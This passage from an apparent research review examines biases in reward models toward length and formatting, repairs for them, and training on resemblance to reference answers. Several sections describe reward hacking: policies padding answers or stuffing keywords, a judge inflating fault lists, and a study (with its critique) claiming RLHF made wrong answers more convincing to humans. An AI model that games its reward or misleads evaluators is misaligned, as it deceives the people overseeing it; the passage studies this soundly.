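These preferences come at least partly from the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite figures showing that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this imbalance. Earlier, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that a reward model could learn to strongly prefer a format even when biased pairs made up less than 1% of its training data.

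Suppose a score is the sum of a content part and a style bonus. The two answers in a Normal pairing have the same style, so their bonuses cancel. Removing the bonus would therefore leave accuracy on Normal pairings unchanged, lower it on Easy pairings and raise it on Hard ones, until all three are equal. For the 2024 Skywork model, accuracy on all three would be 74.7%, and overall accuracy would rise to that figure from 70.1%. The model would still choose the wrong answer in about a quarter of pairs, for reasons unrelated to style.

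A successful repair lowers accuracy on Easy pairings, because some of the original accuracy there came from the style bonus. But if accuracy ends up higher on Hard pairings than on Normal ones, the repair has gone too far and the model now prefers plain answers.

### Separate scores and length corrections

Some reward models have separate outputs, or heads, for quality and style. ODIN, a 2024 method, separates length from the rest of the reward this way so that developers can ignore the length score. Liu and Yao's team tested the idea on Nemotron-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. If the separation worked, correct answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones regardless of length. This happened only for the safety questions. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so a separate head did not help when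 the model could not detect the errors.

An easier fix is to correct the score afterward. Shinoda and colleagues tested two existing corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer. The other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how much of the reward is associated with length, then subtracts that amount.

They compared both with their own method, which edits neurons, the individual units inside the network. They measured how closely each neuron's activity tracked five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the wording of the question. They then fixed the most strongly related neurons at their median activity, so these neurons could no longer respond to differences between answers. The edit affected less than 2% of the neurons, mostly in the early layers, which suggests that reward models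 detect surface features before they process much of the meaning.

### Suppressing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made a more targeted edit. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the reward model's internal activity into separate features. To find the formatting features, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then copies with the markup removed. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference and, without retraining the reward model, set them to zero whenever it scored an answer.

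Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most of the features that responded to Markdown were in the first few layers, which is consistent with what Shinoda and colleagues found for neurons.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the training data instead of the finished model. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the reward model's errors on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairings. They then solved for weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairings and better on Hard ones, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

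They tried a simple version with three targets, one for each difficulty level, and a finer version with 15, which also separated the subjects. The table compares the results with those of the other repairs, in percentage-point changes on RM-Bench. The SteerRM row shows the best of its six main results.

| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | GRM, 2B | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
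| Length regression | GRM, 2B | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Neuron edit | GRM, 2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Neuron edit | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| SteerRM | Tulu 3, 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Reweighting, 3 targets | Gemma 2, 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, 15 targets | Gemma 2, 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

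No repair raised Normal accuracy by more than 1.4 points. As the simple model of a style bonus predicts, removing the style signal changed which errors the reward models made but hardly improved their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones when both had the same style.

The repairs differ in how much accuracy they lose for each gain. SteerRM and the 15-target reweighting gained almost twice as much on Hard pairings as they lost on Easy ones, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 and 1.7 points. The three-target reweighting gained about as much as it lost. Length regression overcorrected FsfairX, whose final accuracy of 59.6% on Easy pairings and 80.1% on Hard ones shows a strong preference for short answers.

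The neuron edit that Shinoda and colleagues present as a way to avoid this trade-off reduced performance very little on Easy pairings, but it also improved performance very little on Hard ones. With FsfairX, the small changes went in the wrong direction.

Style was the main problem in chat but not in code. In chat, the three-target reweighting raised Hard accuracy from 29.9% to 65.9% and left Normal accuracy at about 74%. The model's scores already reflected many of the errors, and removing the style signal let those errors decide more of the comparisons. In code, Hard accuracy stayed at about 29%. Normal accuracy was only 52.2% to begin with, barely better than guessing. The model mostly could not tell working code from broken code, so removing the style signal could do little to improve its accuracy.

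Reweighting also reduced accuracy where length helped identify the correct answer. For questions that sound alarming but are harmless, the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. Those pairs had taught the model not to reward needless refusals.

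The test was also not independent, because the researchers calculated the weights from errors on RM-Bench and then tested the model on the same benchmark. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 points with 15, although they had also consulted that benchmark when choosing the settings.

### Editing the reward head

The reward head is the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score w · h from the answer's vector h. The HARVE team edited only the weights, w. For each reward model, they picked the three or four legal faults that it handled worst and collected training pairs in which it had preferred the faulty answer. The average difference between the vectors of the faulty and good answers gives a direction for each fault. HARVE then subtracts the part of w that lies along these directions:

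w_new = w − αPw

Here Pw is that part of w, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the directions no longer affect the score.

The edit raised accuracy on the chosen faults by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the better of two versions of ordinary retraining on the same examples. The pairs in RewardHackBench are closely matched in length and structure, so a new preference for short answers is less likely to explain this gain than it would be to explain a gain on Hard pairings. The edit had little effect on the remaining faults. Accuracy on these rose in five models and fell slightly in three, although the paper's text describes an improvement in all eight.

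HARVE also tested whether style caused the failures, using a general style direction estimated by comparing long and short good answers. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the chosen faults by 0.8 points on average, and by 15.4 points in one model. Removing the whole fault directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and removing only the part left after taking out style raised it by 5.3. A preference for polish alone therefore does not explain why these models preferred faulty legal answers.

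The team also tested the edited models on RM-Bench, but only on Hard pairings. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 points according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 2.4. Nearly half of the total gain came from one model, RM-Mistral, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1% with the team's chosen α of 2.5. An α above 1 reverses the sign of the subtracted part, so at 2.5 the edited score responds to that part 1.5 times as strongly as before, in the opposite direction. If the directions include some style, as the team's own measurements indicate, part of the gain could come from a new preference for plain answers. Results on Easy pairings would help show whether it does.

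### Choosing an edit for each dataset

BiasReducer, from some of the same researchers, also edits the reward head, but selects its edits automatically. It learns a direction for each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery of the user. For a new set of answers, it checks which features influence the scores most and reduces the model's dependence on them, without using data on which answers people preferred. The researchers capped how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

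Averaged over five reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, and agreement with voters on Arena-StyleConflict rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. RM-Mistral improved the most on Arena-StyleConflict, from 20.3% to 56.1%. Both tests contain only pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, so some of the gains could again come from overcorrection. The cap makes severe overcorrection less likely, but the paper's main results do not include accuracy on the matching Easy pairs.

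Fein and colleagues also removed directions from reward models and checked whether this lowered accuracy elsewhere. They found a direction for length by comparing the wordy and concise correct solutions to GSM8K problems, then removed it from the vector h before the model computed its score. This reduced length bias in both the old model that favored wordy solutions and the newer ones that penalized them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

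The same method did not work for agreement with the user. Reducing the models' preference for a user's wrong suggestion also reduced their preference for a correct one, or caused other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement in much the same way as other qualities of a good answer, so a simple edit cannot remove one without the other.

### From test pairs to a policy's own answers

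Fein and colleagues tested whether removing the length direction leads to better answers by having reward models choose among 64 attempts at each of a new set of GSM8K problems. The removal reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 in size, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length already had little influence on which attempt the models chose, so nearly eliminating that influence made little difference.

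Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label answers, then trained two language models on the labels. The neuron edit changed the trained models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by −0.3 to +1.0 points.

BiasReducer trained two small policies with RM-Mistral as the reward model and had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 grade the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Average words |
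|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 291 |

Qwen3-4B's answers grew by 57 words and hardly improved with the original reward model, but grew by only 11 words and improved by 0.29 points with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B improved about equally with either version, but its answers were shorter with the edited one. The edit reduced padding in both policies but led to better answers in only one. Even that gain is uncertain, because an LLM judge can also have preferences about style.

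A reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench has some connection to how policies trained on it perform. Liu and Yao's team compared four reward models with the policies that other researchers had trained on them. In chat, the reward models with higher Hard accuracy produced policies that relied less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety, RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with policy results, while RewardBench accuracy had a correlation of 0.21. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the team used Normal accuracy for code but Hard accuracy for the other subjects, which could have affected the result.

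The main limitation of all these tests, like that of agreement studies, is that their answers don't come from a policy in training. GPT-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's answers, and GPT-5-mini wrote the faulty legal ones. Arena-StyleConflict uses genuine answers, but the chatbots that wrote them were not trained to raise the scores of the reward models under test. The tests also cover only the features researchers chose in advance. A reward model could get all nine RM-Bench pairings right and still give high scores to answers that never commit to a conclusion, because none of the pairings tests for that.

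## Training on resemblance to a reference answer

Training is a harder test of a score than ranking, because the policy keeps writing new answers and each step makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Suppose a policy trained on ROUGE-L at first merely repeated the question in one of every thousand answers. If those answers scored higher than its others, it could be repeating the question most of the time by the end of training.

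Researchers trained translation systems on BLEU and similar measures of word overlap long before chatbots. Chang and colleagues describe two lines of this work. Minimum Risk Training adjusted a system to lower its expected error, as measured by BLEU. Policy-gradient methods sampled translations, scored them and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The policy-gradient signals were noisy, which made training unstable, and several groups found that output quality got worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the idea deserves another try because base models, references and training algorithms have all improved.

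### BLEU as a reward

Their method, BLEUBERI, uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. An answer with a BLEU score of only 0.12 therefore becomes more probable if the other seven score about 0.08. But the division also gives tiny gaps between scores as much weight as large ones, so if all eight answers match the reference about equally well, training mostly reinforces accidental word matches.

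Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written about 45% of the references in the larger set, and language models had written the rest. They compared training on resemblance to the references with training on a random reward, training to imitate the references, and training on the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GPT-4.1 mini to grade the trained models on four benchmarks of general requests.

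| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced about 90% of the reward model's gain on Qwen2.5-7B and about 60% on the 3B model. The random reward hardly helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from the comparison with references and not from reinforcement learning as such.

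How imitation compares with BLEU training depends on how long the imitation lasts. After one pass through the data, imitation left Qwen2.5-7B well behind the BLEU-trained version. After 1,250 steps, the same number as BLEU training, imitation did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and almost equaled it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Even so, the results show only that BLEU training can pass on what the references contain, and longer imitation did this about as well or better.

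The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest ones raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 45.3. Training on the easiest ones, where the untrained model's answers already resembled the references, lowered it slightly, to 33.4.

The choice of references mattered as much. Training with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's references led to an average score of 42.4, but training with Gemini 2.5 Pro's led to only 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, while training cut the policy's answers off at 512. The brevity penalty would have applied to nearly everything the policy wrote, which may have taught it to write longer answers without improving them.

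### Checking BLEU's gains another way

Chang and colleagues also tested factual accuracy with VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks whether web search results support them. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that were supported.

| Questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
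| AskHistorians | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

BLEU came first on all three. On VeriScore's main measure, which also gives credit for making enough claims, it came first on two and was 0.2 points behind the reward model on FreshQA. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so training with BLEU may have made the policy more accurate, or may only have reduced its accuracy less than the other methods did.

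An answer can also be wrong even if most of its claims count as supported. When asked the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka and wrote as if it were 2023, although she had died in April 2022. The BLEU policy wrote the most about her life, adding that she had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances. VeriScore marked most of the 19 claims in that answer as supported, including the claim that she was the oldest living person.

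For each of 120 prompts, two of the paper's co-authors compared an answer from the BLEU policy with one from the reward-model policy, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5%. When both annotators had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately. The test shows that the BLEU policy did not simply learn to produce garbled text that matches words in the reference, but it is too small to establish that the two policies are equally good.

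Before this test, the researchers removed opening phrases that would have revealed the source. The BLEU policy began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of its references contained the word, so the reward for matching them probably didn't teach this habit directly. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit left over from Qwen's pretraining, so a new verbal habit is not always a sign of reward hacking.

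### Giving the reference to a judge

Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring answers against a reference: word matching and a language model that reads the reference. They trained two models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. They trained each model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the best answer more probable relative to the worst and needs no separate reward model.

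ROUGE and BERTScore rated the answers by their similarity to DeepSeek-V3's. In two other versions, the model judged its own answers, either without a reference or with the RefEval prompt, which includes the reference as an aid. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. The table shows results against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH), two benchmarks.

| Scorer | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
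|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Self-judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-judge, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Here even ROUGE brought some improvement after imitation. But a judge with no reference did better than either similarity score, so the ability to assess an answer mattered more than having a reference to compare it with. Giving the judge the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest of these gains, on Arena-Hard with Qwen, is within the margin of error. Coding and mathematics benefited substantially in both models, which makes sense if the reference mainly helps the judge notice wrong answers.

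RefEval still beat the reference-free judge with Llama when the references came from GPT-4o mini, which is weaker than a frontier model. The margin was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

### Judges that share the reward's bias

Language models graded the answers on both of those benchmarks and on all four in the main BLEUBERI comparison. If a grader and a reward favor the same surface features, training on the reward will raise the grade whether or not the answers improve. AlpacaEval adjusts its results for length, but a grader can also favor layout or a confident tone.

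The clearest example comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025). In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, they trained PrefBERT, a small scorer with 150 million parameters, on about 19,000 rated answers to predict an answer's quality rating from the answer and a reference. They then used PrefBERT and three other rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions well. One of the other rewards was GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters that doesn't use a reference.

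GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also graded answers to 150 prompts by the same criteria, with the models' names hidden.

| Training | GPT-4's grade | Human grade | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Imitation | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

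GPT-4 gave the GRM policy the highest grade of all the trained models, so an experiment that relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported a success. Human graders put the policy well below the untrained model. By step 60 of training, its answers were filling the 1,024-token limit. The grading criteria included conciseness, but GPT-4 did not mark the answers down enough for their length.

PrefBERT's improvement is more credible because it appears in both columns. Its size is uncertain, because the paper reports human grades of 3.5 to 3.6 for the policy on each of the three datasets but an overall grade of 3.36, and an average cannot be lower than every number in it. The graders were PrefBERT's developers. The policy used Markdown in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and the graders often found its answers easier to read because of their structure.

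Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore lowered the model's ratings from GPT-4 but barely changed its ratings from people. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did worse, with its GPT-4 rating falling from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. But when Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on BERTScore, it averaged 44.2, close to the result with BLEU.

The references probably account for much of this difference. Some of Li and colleagues' references came from Reddit explanations and an older OpenAI model. Imitating them lowered the model's grade by a full point, so the model was already writing better answers than the references. In BLEUBERI, the starting models were weaker, and imitating the references improved them. A few steps of imitation could therefore be a quick check before training on resemblance. If copying the references makes a model worse, rewarding resemblance to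 them is unlikely to help.

The GRM result is also relevant to BLEUBERI. The BLEU policy based on Qwen2.5-7B used Markdown in 71% of its answers, compared with 48% for the policy trained on one pass of imitation, so GPT-4.1 mini may have scored its answers higher partly because of their layout. Length is less likely to have raised the scores, because the BLEU policy's answers were about a quarter shorter.

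### Gains on tests with answer keys

Tests with answer keys are less open to this problem, since a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question gets no credit for good layout. Dou and colleagues used 13 such tests to evaluate policies trained with POLAR, their reward model that compares an answer with a reference. They collected 1.25 million prompts and had GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 write a reference answer to each. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR, compared with 49.64 with WorldPM, the strongest rival reward model.

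In five of the 20 benchmarks, language models grade answers to general requests. Thirteen have known answers or run the model's code, and the other two test how well a model follows instructions. The table shows average gains for the first two groups separately, calculated from the paper's results by category.

| Policy | POLAR, LLM-graded | POLAR, answer keys | WorldPM, LLM-graded | WorldPM, answer keys |
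|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | +13.3 | +3.6 | +10.8 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +21.4 | +4.6 | +5.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.2 | +4.1 | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +14.9 | +2.7 | +9.5 | −0.1 |

Most of Llama's headline gain came from the five LLM-graded benchmarks. But POLAR also improved all four policies on the tests with answer keys, by more than WorldPM did in every case. These smaller gains are better evidence that training on resemblance can make answers more correct.

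A model's score on a test with an answer key can rise because the model has learned to state its choice in the form the grading program expects, so these results are not conclusive. Three tests account for about three-quarters of Llama's gain on tests with answer keys. On one of them, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, Llama rose from 46.9% to 67.8%. InternLM3 started at 88.9%, so some of Llama's improvement may be in how it gave its answers. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy fell by 10 points.

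When Dou and colleagues instead trained three of the policies to imitate the same references, each policy's average score on the 13 tests fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. All three had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and copying other models' text may have disrupted what they had learned. With POLAR as the reward, the policy kept writing its own answers and learned which of them came closest to the reference.

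Dou and colleagues also removed parts of POLAR to see what each contributed. A conventional reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same rankings but without references, raised InternLM3's 20-benchmark average from 56.49 to 59.73. Adding references raised it another 1.03 points, to 60.76. Adding POLAR's first stage, in which the reward model learns to recognize answers from the same policy, raised it a further 2.42 points, to 63.18. With the smaller reward models, the two gains were 1.85 and 3.15 points.

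In one example, POLAR scored answers to the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference was a sentence giving the answer, 3. A copy of that sentence with 2 in place of 3 scored −9.5, while a reworded sentence with the right number scored −1.3. POLAR penalized the one-character change far more than the rewording, which BLEU cannot do. But a correct answer that first listed the letters scored −6.5, apparently because the reference did not list them.

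The second request was for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A near copy of the reference that replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.7. An accurate, witty summary in different words scored higher, at −6.9. An accurate summary without wit scored −8.6, below the false one, so an answer with false content could still outscore an accurate one if it had the right style. These examples, which Dou and colleagues chose as illustrations, don't show how often either pattern occurs.

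### Separate rewards for content and style

Most resemblance scores mix content with style. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept the two apart in a method called RLVRR. For the content reward, a language model lists the key points of a reference and picks out short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program scores each key point as follows:

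content score = L / max(keywords in the reference, keywords in the answer)

L is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the two texts share, computed as in ROUGE-L. The content reward is the average over the key points. For the style reward, the language model writes short programs that check features of the reference such as its length and use of Markdown. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

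The researchers started with models that had not been trained to follow instructions and trained them on 10,000 prompts, using reference answers written by GPT-4o mini. The table gives averages for five benchmarks of open-ended requests, most of them graded by language models, and for four tests with answer keys in general knowledge, science, mathematics and code.

| Training | 3B, open-ended | 3B, answer keys | 7B, open-ended | 7B, answer keys |
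|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 65.7 | 11.6 | 74.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 65.5 | 12.6 | 74.4 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 68.0 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| Imitation | 26.7 | 68.8 | 36.3 | 77.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 69.0 | 37.3 | 77.1 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 70.0 | 39.8 | 78.2 |

RLVRR came first in all four columns. Models trained with BLEU did better than the untrained models but worse than those trained by imitation, a weaker result than in the main BLEUBERI comparison. Jiang and colleagues may have put BLEU at a disadvantage by sampling prompts at random after a quality check, whereas Chang and colleagues picked prompts with low BLEU scores.

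When Jiang and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, RLVRR again raised average scores much more on open-ended requests (7.1 and 5.4 points) than on questions with answer keys (0.6 and 0.2 points). Some of the open-ended gain may also reflect similarities between related models, because GPT-4o mini wrote the references and GPT-4.1 mini graded one of the benchmarks.

A separate experiment on mathematics is more encouraging. The untrained 3B model averaged 46.1% on six mathematics tests. Training with a verifier that checked final answers raised this to 51.9%. Training on the same kind of problems with RLVRR, which rewards matching keywords and style, raised it to 51.1%. However, a reference solution to a mathematics problem normally contains the correct result, which is likely to be chosen as a keyword, so RLVRR may also have been rewarding correct answers.

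### Rewards for saying more

The denominator in RLVRR's content score proved essential. When Jiang and colleagues used a simpler score, the share of the reference's keywords found anywhere in the answer, the 3B model's open-ended average dropped from 31.1 to 17.8. The policy had learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible. If a reference has four keywords and an answer repeats them until it has 12, the simpler score is 100%, but the content score is at most 4/12, or 33%.

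In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. A judge with only two options can often pick correctly for bad reasons. They found that flawed critiques accompanied 20% to 30% of correct choices, even in leading models. They therefore gave the judge a bonus when it chose correctly and its critique also resembled one written by a person. To measure resemblance, another language model extracted the main points of both critiques and matched them.

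In a test on 49 hand-labeled critiques, the most accurate measure of this resemblance was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. It correctly distinguished good critiques from bad ones 94% of the time. The researchers still did not train on it, because they found it tended to cause reward hacking. Recall does not penalize extra points, so a judge could plausibly raise its score by listing as many faults as possible.

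They used the F1 score instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match the human's. If a person makes two points and the judge makes ten, including both of those, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2. F1 is then 0.33, below the 0.5 that the judge needed for the bonus. In the 49-critique test, the best F1 measure had been only one critique less accurate than recall. That ranking test was too small to distinguish the two reliably, and it did not show how differently they would behave in training.

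With the F1 bonus, average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%.) Wang and colleagues also had the judges choose among eight attempts at programming problems, where correctness can be checked by running the code. A single attempt succeeded 77.1% of the time. When a judge trained only on correct choices picked the attempt, the success rate fell to 75.0%, but it rose to 86.0% when the judge trained with the bonus did. On mathematics problems the two judges were closer, at 66.0% and 67.6%, up from 62.9% for a single attempt. Rewarding resemblance to expert reasoning improved correctness here, though the reward also required the right choice.

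### Rewards for form alone

RLVRR combines a content reward with a style reward, and testing each alone shows how much style contributes. The 3B model's open-ended average rose from 9.6 to 18.1 with only the style reward and to 28.3 with only the content reward. A random reward gave 11.0, so checks on features such as length and layout accounted for some of the gain in the graders' scores. Base models often ramble or ignore the request, so learning the form of an answer may be a real improvement at that stage.

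Rewards for form have also raised mathematics scores, which depend on the final answer. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that, early in training, rewarding well-formed solutions without checking the answers improved a model about as much as rewarding correctness. It also reports that adding a reward for suitable length extended the gains. This seems to conflict with *What Broke & Why*, where the format reward rose but accuracy did not.

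The two results are compatible if they depend on what the model could already do. A model that can solve many problems may still lose marks because it runs past the length limit or puts its answer where the grading program doesn't check. A reward for form corrects these faults, so accuracy rises toward the level the model's existing ability allows. The same reward doesn't help a model that can't solve the problems.

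Experiments with random rewards support this explanation. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a random reward raised the 3B Qwen model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 54.0% to 59.7%. RLVRR reached 60.6%, while the other rewards and imitation all finished between 58.2% and 59.9%. Nearly all of the improvement on that test therefore required no information about which answers were good. The 7B model's accuracy, initially 69.4%, fell slightly with random rewards. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen models' math performance but not that of Llama or OLMo models, apparently by bringing out reasoning habits Qwen had already learned.

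Rewarding a format can also impose one that doesn't suit the task. Chang and colleagues required their BLEU policy to reason between designated tags before answering general requests, and added a reward for using the tags. Its benchmark average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. They also changed the length limit and batch size in that run, so the tags may not be the only cause, but step-by-step working helps less with a short piece of writing than with an equation.

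## Training on learned preferences and expert rubrics

If a training prompt has no reference answer, the score has to estimate whether experts would approve of the policy's answer. A reward model learns to make this estimate from past comparisons of answers, while a rubric lists what experts would look for. With either method, training can lead the policy to produce answers that the comparisons or rubric did not cover.

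Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the typical result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimized answers against learned reward models, the proxies, and measured true quality with a larger reward model that stood in for human judges. As a policy moved away from its starting point, both scores rose at first, but then the true score peaked and fell. The proxy score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

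Selecting among a model's answers can produce the same curve without any training. In the main experiment of *From Curiosity to Caution*, the small language model Llama-3.2-3B answered each question up to 512 times, and OASST, an older open reward model, picked one answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when OASST picked from 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

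The reward model placed a wrong answer to one GSM8K problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored. The problem was to find the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Raymond does 200 pounds and David does 100, so the correct answer is 100. The wrong answer had numbered steps and an equation, but it halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The model ranked a short, correct answer to another problem 976th out of 1,000.

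The wrong answer also left out the required final line. If the grading program rejects answers without that line, some of the decline at high n may come from missing final lines instead of worse reasoning. This could help explain the near-zero result on BigBench-Hard.

The researchers addressed this by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, so a large prediction error indicated an unusual answer. Subtracting the error from the score raised GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, at 22.1%.

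### Convincing wrong answers

Preference training might also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a language model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the model better at its tasks. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

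Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The software cut each story off after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

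When they ran the original setup for one of the two reward models in the story task, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released for this training already chose B 88.5% of the time.

The re-examination team then gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; guessing would give 50%. The reward model was trained on general human preferences, not correctness labels, so this is good evidence that preference training can make answers more correct when the reward model has access to the material it needs.

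In its summary, the team attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but its control experiment does not support that. When the team cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn the right answers, but the older model or the different prompt may have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

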